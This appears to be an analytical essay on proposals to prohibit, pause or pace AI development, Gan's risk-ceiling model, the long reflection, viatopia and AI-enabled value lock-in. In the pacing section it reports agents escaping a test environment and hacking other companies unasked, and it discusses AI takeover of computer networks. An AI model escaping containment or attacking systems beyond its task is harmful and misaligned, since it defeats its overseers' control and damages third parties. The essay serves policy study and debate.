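Bostrom calculates how long people might want to wait for superintelligence, but someone would have to enforce the wait. Proposals to stop or slow AI differ most in how long the restriction would last. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired that people should give up some technologies for good. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty against advanced AI with no end date. A public statement in October 2025 called for a ban until two conditions were met. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter requesting the means to slow development, and in September Amodei called for a slowdown to begin.

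| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would end the restriction | Long-run goal it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | The most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them | Nothing | A human future without the most powerful machines |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms | No stated date | Any, including superintelligence after a very long delay |
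| Statement of October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Any that the public accepts |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Does not apply | Any |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Improving AI faster than safety work can follow | Safety work catching up, perhaps after a year or two | Cures for most major diseases and an age of abundance |

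### Giving up the technology for good

Joy worried that intelligent robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves, so a single mistake or attack could keep spreading. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but he thought small groups might one day need little more than knowledge to cause as much harm. He therefore wanted to limit research as well as products, and suggested inspections and a code of conduct for scientists. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. That precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme.

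An EA Forum contributor who signs as H.F. took relinquishment further and asked why people could not accept the human condition as it was. In the world H.F. describes, nobody develops AGI, uploads a mind or extends life more than modestly. Everyone dies within about 100 years of birth, and this continues for more than 10,000 years. Bostrom would class this as permanent stagnation.

Keeping such a ban in force would be extremely hard. Even if the chance of somebody breaking it were only 5% per century, it would have about a 0.6% chance of lasting 10,000 years. H.F. set this problem aside at first, but wrote in January 2024 that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic.

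### Prohibition until superintelligence is safe

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be able to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. The limit is so low because nobody knows how little computing power a dangerous system might need, and better algorithms would reduce that amount.

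Bostrom notes that they suggest using genetic engineering to produce extremely intelligent people who could guide the world safely to superintelligence. That would take decades, since a child born in 2030 would probably not be doing research before 2050. Nielsen (2024) warns in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that ways of increasing human intelligence might help against an AI that had escaped control, but could also give people new means of doing harm.

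The one-sentence October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its supporters range from Prince Harry to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*.

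The statement sets no threshold for either condition and no procedure for deciding whether it has been met. Scientists might never reach a consensus about a system nobody is allowed to build, especially if Bostrom is right that safety research will go fastest once researchers have the system to study. Supporters can answer that the statement doesn't prohibit weaker systems, so researchers could learn from those. The demand for public support partly addresses Häggström's objection about consent, but it doesn't specify which public, and a large majority in a few rich countries would not amount to the world's consent.

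### Pacing

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in one country or worldwide reach a given level of capability (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the July letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees warn that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. In Mowshowitz's copy, their only request is that the American government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers* (2026) reports that the signatories include senior executives and want these tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary.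 OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which did not require them to slow down.

The employees say competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where all would do better by cooperating but each is tempted not to. That July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman, usually a supporter of fast development, then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

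In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks that nobody asked for. He fears that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could take over large networks of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope for "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability".

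Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies keep their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, which he expects to be much harder.

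Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubts research will slow, though he thinks companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

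*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the basic argument for restraint, which is that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next AI they build will not destroy humanity. How much time depends on how hard alignment is. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has to assume competent work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the difficulty, an extra year or two would only postpone the disaster.

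### What the public and governments say

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the October 2025 statement, polled 2,000 American adults at about the same time. It reported that 64% thought developers should never create superhuman AI, or should not create it until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of British adults said they would support outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI models.

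The American figure includes both people who want a conditional ban and people who want a permanent one. Campaigners for restrictions commissioned both polls. Few people would object to asking for proof of safety, and the answers don't show how long people would be willing to wait or how much medical progress they would give up in the meantime.

Governments were less receptive to Amodei. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and keep the technology under American control. The newspaper had some reason to think so, since Amodei wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China while also asking the Chinese government to cooperate.

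No binding limit on the development of superintelligence appears to exist as of early December 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei was still proposing principles for legislation, and the steps Anthropic had taken towards them were voluntary. He wants any law to contain at least five elements, including a speed limit.

### Medicine without superintelligence

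Living people would lose much less from a prohibition if narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, could provide most of the medicine they hope for. AlphaFold, for example, cannot make plans or act on them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous at once. He thinks people could keep most of AI's benefits by building systems that lack at least one of these qualities.

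Narrow AI could make waiting easier even without ending ageing. Suppose a 40-year-old has a 0.2% risk of dying this year, and the risk doubles with every seven years of age. If medicine lowers death rates by 1.5% a year, roughly the recent pace in rich countries, the person has an even chance of reaching about 81. If narrow AI sped up this decline to 5% a year, they would have an even chance of reaching 100 and outliving a 60-year ban.

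Nobody knows whether narrow AI could do that much. Bostrom doubts that even systems close to AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. Superintelligence might not reduce them quickly either, since its first treatments would face some of the same delays.

A more serious doubt is whether the AI could stay narrow. Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade depends on AI that can design experiments and direct laboratories across all of biology. A system that could replace a biologist would have much of the generality and autonomy that Aguirre wants to avoid. People could keep the AI narrow and do the rest of the work themselves, but would lose much of the speed.

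Nielsen's essay suggests a further difficulty, because he thinks a technology's danger depends on how much power it gives people, whether or not it escapes their control. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

Keeping AI narrow does more to prevent AI from taking over than to prevent people from misusing it. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had made their drug-finding software look for poisons instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them, and making a chemical weapon takes much more than a design.

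### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, a pause might come too early and make people less willing to stop later, when stopping would help more. The most important objections are that the work might move elsewhere or never resume.

If some countries stopped, development could continue in secret or in less careful and less cooperative states. Supporters of a ban reply that large AI projects are hard to hide because they need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

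Such checks would become less reliable the longer a ban lasted. If algorithms improved enough each year to halve the computing power needed, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research on algorithms for this reason, but inspectors would find that research much harder to detect than a data centre.

A national ban might exempt military work. Bostrom thinks such an exemption would favour destructive uses of AI, reduce public oversight and make it easier for a small group to seize power. This objection is strong against a national ban but much weaker against a treaty that covers both governments and companies. Bostrom accepts that an international prohibition with effective inspections might avoid some of these dangers.

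He is more worried that such a prohibition would never end, since development could not continue anywhere. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. On each planned launch date, they might decide to wait a little longer, even if nobody was inconsistent. If the decision always belonged to healthy people with decades to live, each new group might have good personal reasons to wait while older people kept dying. Enforcing the ban could also require a system of control that later became a global tyranny.

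Supporters can reply that a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed. The strength of this reply depends on how much a ban would reduce the risk of extinction, how likely it would be to become permanent, and how bad the resulting stagnation would be. Suppose a ban would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%. Someone who thought permanent stagnation was as bad as extinction should still support the ban unless it had more than about a 16% chance of becoming permanent. Someone who thought stagnation was half as bad could accept a chance of up to about 32%.

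Bostrom most favors a pause that a leading company takes on its own, using up its lead to make its system safer. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is the least likely kind to become permanent. But it would also be very short, because leading companies are only months ahead.

### Gan's ceiling and deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan studies whether a government could promise to limit both danger and delay. A risk ceiling would cap the monthly chance of catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI. A deadline would prevent any stage of AI from arriving more than a year late, because a rival might otherwise take the lead.

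Gan models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that beats the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and half of the lab's computing power goes to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. The monthly hazard rate is:

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × e^(−*S*)

Here *F* is how capable the AI is and *F*′ is how fast it is improving. The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of running a system at that level, *k*(*F*) is the danger of each further improvement, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard.

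Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. To meet the ceiling, researchers would have to halve that danger nearly six times. This would take about 17 months if all computing power went to safety, and the deadline allows 30. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

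He proposes that the lab spend a year on safety research alone and then follow its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after that year the lab needs one-eighth of it for development instead of half. It can use the rest for safety, but customers receive nothing until month 30.

| Plan | Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's assumption | Chance of catastrophe | Value customers lose over five years |
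|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None |
| One year of safety research, then all spare computing power for safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same plan | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing power for safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

These percentages depend on assumptions, and Gan says they are not estimates. The 75% risk at full speed, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay are the AI Futures Project's judgments. It also judged that outside safety assessments would reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treats those assessments as equivalent to a one-year pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to reduce the risk by that much. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10%,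 the plan that leaves a risk of 8% in the table would leave about 0.6%.

The most uncertain number is the productivity of safety research. Gan assumes that each month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so two years would remove about 87%. Bostrom uses 10% a year in some of his examples, and at that rate two years would remove only 19%. The benefit of Amodei's extra year or two could therefore be anywhere from small to very large. Gan's plan also depends on early discoveries still working on later systems. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful as AI advanced, even the productivity he assumes would not be enough.

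A monthly ceiling on risk can also sound safer than it is. Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6% for each of three companies. If all three stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The total is much lower under his plan because the risk reaches the ceiling only at the end.

If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that slowed development by limiting its share of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer. A one-year pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and the lab would later pass through the dangerous stages faster. Bostrom sees this same build-up of computing power as a reason to fear pauses, since AI might advance explosively when they end. In Gan's model, developing twice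 as fast doubles the monthly danger of new steps. If it more than doubled that danger, an early pause could make catastrophe more likely.

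## Postponing the choice of a final goal

Most proposals to slow AI leave open what people should eventually do with it. Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill think keeping that question open could be the aim for now. They want humanity to reach a position from which it can choose well, and to avoid irreversible choices until then.

Ord described three steps for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). It would first reach existential security, which he defines as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*). It would then enter a long reflection, a period of safety in which people work out what they want. It would wait until after this reflection to try to achieve its full potential, for example by spreading to the stars.

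Safety has to come before reflection because the risk of extinction adds up over a long discussion. If the annual chance of extinction were one in 1,000, humanity would have about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 years of debate. If it were one in 100,000, humanity's chance of survival would be about 90%.

Ord wants people to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before each step that might fix much of the future, such as genetically improving human biology or letting people adopt very different kinds of body. He doesn't ask them to settle every question in ethics first.

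Suggestions about how long this would take vary widely. *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) quotes Ord's "centuries (or more)" and MacAskill's 2018 remark that it might take a million years. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), suggests tens of thousands of years, perhaps aided by improved cognitive ability.

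On an impersonal view, the loss from waiting this long is small. The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach every year, but Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the loss is only about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a million years of reflection would reduce what humanity could reach by 0.02%.

### Survival multiplied by quality

Reflection is more valuable if most futures in which humanity survives would be disappointing. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Introducing Better Futures* that they probably would be, and concludes that improving those futures may matter about as much as survival. Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome doesn't account for this, because it treats an acceptable future and a superb one as equally good.

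MacAskill's model multiplies *S*, the chance that humanity survives the near-term dangers, by *F*, how good the future would then be as a share of the best feasible future. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works, defines failing to "survive" as anything that soon locks in a future of almost no value. An AI takeover could therefore count as failure even if people lived through it.

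Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's view. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk to survival.

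In the table, the first two rows use MacAskill's numbers, and the others apply his formula to more optimistic estimates of *F*.

| Chance of survival | Quality of the future if humanity survives | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from perfecting the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90 points |
| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 16 points |
| 50% | 90% | 45 points | 5 points |

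The argument therefore depends on *F* being low. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of another essay in the series, gives one reason it might be. If the value of a future is the product of several factors, a bad result on any one of them loses most of the value. For instance, a society could be rich, free and peaceful and still keep vast numbers of digital minds in misery. Five factors that each reached half their potential would give only about 3% of the best outcome.

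This depends partly on ethics. On what the essay calls fussy views, few futures are nearly as good as the best one. For example, a utilitarian who sees no limit to how much happiness is worth having would regard a pleasant civilisation that never left the solar system as a nearly total loss. On easygoing views, the same civilisation might be 90% as good as the best future, and preventing extinction would again be the larger problem.

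MacAskill thinks the best objection to his argument is that nobody knows how to improve *F*. The 36-fold difference in the first row is between completely solving one problem and completely solving the other. If the same amount of work would remove 1% of the risk to survival but only 1/36 of 1% of the shortfall in quality, working on either problem would be equally worthwhile. He says he is confident that the two priorities are of similar importance, but not that quality should come first.

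He has another, more speculative reason for giving extinction less weight. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he estimates a better than even chance that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If either replacement were as good as our civilisation, preventing human extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it seems. Nobody has evidence for either probability, and people who care about humanity in particular would not accept another species as a replacement.

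### Viatopia

MacAskill later named his own intermediate goal "viatopia", which he defines in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He thinks people can recognise a good position without knowing where they should go from it, just as a teenager who has no idea what career they want can still see that a good education will help. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that although he is a moral philosopher he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like.

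MacAskill's exact definition requires a viatopia to have an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which he defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with a 60% chance of that outcome and a 40% chance of a worthless future would qualify, but one certain to stay pleasant forever at a tenth of the best feasible value would not. On his illustrative figures, the present world's expected value is 8% of that of the guaranteed outcome, so it would have to rise about sixfold to qualify.

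He suggests that any society would benefit from certain things whatever it was aiming for:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He adds conditions that would help a society steer:

- keeping a wide variety of futures possible
- helping people become more able and more willing to reflect on their values
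- arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time
- making decisions in ways that give people as much as possible of what they value
- keeping these arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them

The lists are provisional, and the long reflection is only one way of meeting them. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which starts from an ideal society, and with protopianism, which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks past utopias look repellent today and that ours would look just as bad to our descendants. Protopianism gives no guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to become wiser.

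People who solve problems one by one already want much of what is on his first list. The approaches lead to different choices when a convenient solution closes off options. For example, letting whoever reaches a star system first keep it would quickly settle disputes over ownership, but it might make the distribution of wealth permanent.

The second list also contains a tension, because arrangements that nobody can easily overturn are themselves partly locked in. MacAskill accepted this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes him arguing that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". The essay criticizes this as politically obtuse and says he pays too little attention to conscience. Someone whose religion already prescribes how to live would be unlikely to see permanent exploration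 as neutral.

### How AI could make values permanent

Postponing the choice is useless if somebody else makes it in the meantime. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve institutions and values for extremely long periods. They say that a feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. This can happen even if change remains possible, since rulers might be free to alter their laws but never want to.

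Forethought restates their argument by imagining that one government or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution for ever:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do this, for instance by making all police and military robots obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building robots that don't.
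3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

The last step would be like letting Americans ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it. No past ruler could do this, because officials die and heirs have their own ideas.

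Copying makes the system very resistant to accidents. Suppose there are ten storage sites, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction every year, and engineers replace any that are lost. The chance of losing all ten in one year is one in 10^20, or about one in 100 billion over a billion years. But a war or a deliberate attack could hit every site at once. If the chance of that were one in a million a year, the system would have an even chance of lasting about 700,000 years. The remaining threats are worldwide catastrophes and intelligent opponents, which a world government with superintelligent police would be well placed to prevent.

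The plan works only if the AGI is aligned, so progress on alignment makes this danger greater. It also requires the AGI to apply an old constitution to situations its writers never imagined. Reloading the original AGI guarantees that the same system interprets the constitution, but its answer may still not be sensible. Karnofsky's argument about this century also relies on lock-in, and he admits in *Weak point in most important century lock in* that his case for it is "pretty hand-wavy".

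A single world power isn't essential. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could inspect the other's AI. Territory could also become fixed if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, because whoever settled them could keep them.

No regime has lasted forever, but a future one might. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. New inventions have often upset old powers, but at technological maturity there would be few inventions left to do so.

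He also thinks rulers could start with much less than permanent control, through a process he calls lock-in escape velocity. A government secure for ten years might use that time to become secure for another 20, then 40, and so on. Ten of these periods would last more than 10,000 years. If the government had a 90% chance of getting through each period, it would have about a 35% chance of getting through all ten. If it instead had a 90% chance of getting through each decade, it would have almost no chance of lasting that long. The difference comes entirely from assuming that each period of security is twice as long as the last, a pattern no government has yet sustained for long.

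In MacAskill's personal judgement, events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through mechanisms other than extinction or AI takeover. If he is right about these mechanisms, they also answer a common objection to his series, that the effects of any improvement short of preventing extinction will fade over time.

### Rulers who do not die

Radical life extension could contribute to lock-in by removing the turnover that death brings. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future* quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill attributes the danger of AGI partly to its potential immortality. People might also become immortal. Forethought imagines a case in which Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

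Medicine could keep a ruler in power without copying, and would give rulers more to gain from staying. If ageing ended and the yearly risk of death were one in 1,400, a court of nine judges who served for life would lose a member to death about once every 155 years.

The evidence is mixed on how far change depends on people dying. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. But a surviving regime can still change. Stalin's successors released more than a million prisoners within months of his death, and China began opening its economy two years after Mao died.

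The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation takes over. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this using the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. This supports Planck, though a field could get the same benefit if its leading figures retired.

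People also change their minds while they are alive. Gallup found that American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. Support also rose a great deal among older people, many of whom must have abandoned their earlier views.

Democracies already remove leaders without waiting for them to die, and they could extend term limits to judges, company founders and professors. Term limits would deal with much of the problem in countries where powerful people obey the rules, but they would do nothing about dictators, whom MacAskill worries about most. Banning life extension would not prevent lock-in either, because rulers who can design AIs or choose their children's preferences can pass on their values without living for ever.

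### A regime that might never end

Hanson objects that the long reflection would require an oppressive world government. Irreversible change is normal, because many small local choices about work, family and technology add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could realistically undo. Preventing all such change for centuries would mean controlling ordinary life everywhere, whereas preventing a nuclear war means stopping only a few exceptional acts.

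He also doubts that the regime would end. People would grow used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could refuse, in which case a policy meant to prevent lock-in would have caused it. If 100 groups each had a veto and an independent 95% chance of agreeing to move on, the chance that all of them agreed would be only 0.6%.

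*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This is plausible because people often learn what they value by trying new ways of living. If they couldn't test their ideas in practice, their debate might gradually turn to questions that don't matter.

Ord can reply that he wants reflection before each bold and irreversible step, which asks for much less than freezing society. He is wary of a world government with a single point of control, and guesses that the best route to safety is to have only the binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. But weaker rules would allow more irreversible change during the reflection. MacAskill avoids some of the difficulty by dropping the requirement that viatopia last a long time.

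A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* traces the dispute to values, saying that Hanson doesn't aim for a future that is good by present human standards. This may explain why he has little interest in the benefits of reflection, but it doesn't answer his practical objection. That objection should worry people who share Ord's values even more, because they would lose the future they hope for.

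Felix Stocker, quoted by Hanson, raises a related problem with the order of the steps. Making humanity safe may require radically different political institutions, perhaps a global government, but the reflection is supposed to come before such momentous decisions. The reference entry *Long reflection* concludes that safety and keeping options open may have to be traded off against each other throughout, with neither coming first. This seems right, and viatopia fits it better than three separate steps do, because it lists both as conditions.

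### Whether reflection would lead to agreement

Even free and peaceful reflection might not produce an answer. Moral philosophers have had a long time to reflect, yet in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, roughly a third of philosophers favoured each of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, so correcting their flaws would be a long process that might fail.

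Ideas can also spread for reasons other than being true. *The Precipice* acknowledges this but argues that rigorous debate makes truth count for more. AI could help or harm such debate. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he would like AI advisers to help people reflect on their values without pushing a particular moral theory. He also worried that flattering AIs could reinforce people's existing political and ethical views, and that a handful of companies decide how these advisers behave.

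MacAskill himself doubts that people will converge on the right values by default. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares humanity to an expedition looking for a small, distant island. The whole ship might reach it if the crew navigate well and are trying to get there. But it might be enough for a few people in smaller boats to find it, if the others will trade with them.

Trade can work when people want different things. Someone who wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds and someone who wants Earth left as it is can both get nearly everything they want. Trade works badly when one group thinks another's way of life is an atrocity, for example because it involves creating minds that suffer.

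### People who die during the deliberation

The long reflection seems to sacrifice little only if the loss is measured by how many galaxies become unreachable during the delay. If people put off life-extending medicine for a century while they deliberated, almost everyone now alive would die before the century ended, which would defeat the purpose on a person-affecting view.

MacAskill notes that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might not take very long. That would help only if thinking is the slow part. People may need to live with a new idea for years before they accept it, however quickly an AI can list the arguments.

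A more direct reply is to treat ageing first and deliberate afterwards, so that people alive today would have little reason to resent the wait. This order fits viatopia, which includes abundance and advanced technology. One commenter on Hanson's post suggests extending life to 10,000 years and using that time to decide whether to go further.

This order still carries some risk of lock-in, since the first people to receive the treatment may include those who already hold power. It is also possible only if the treatment doesn't depend on superintelligence. Otherwise, people would have to choose a superintelligence's values before doing the reflection meant to guide that choice.
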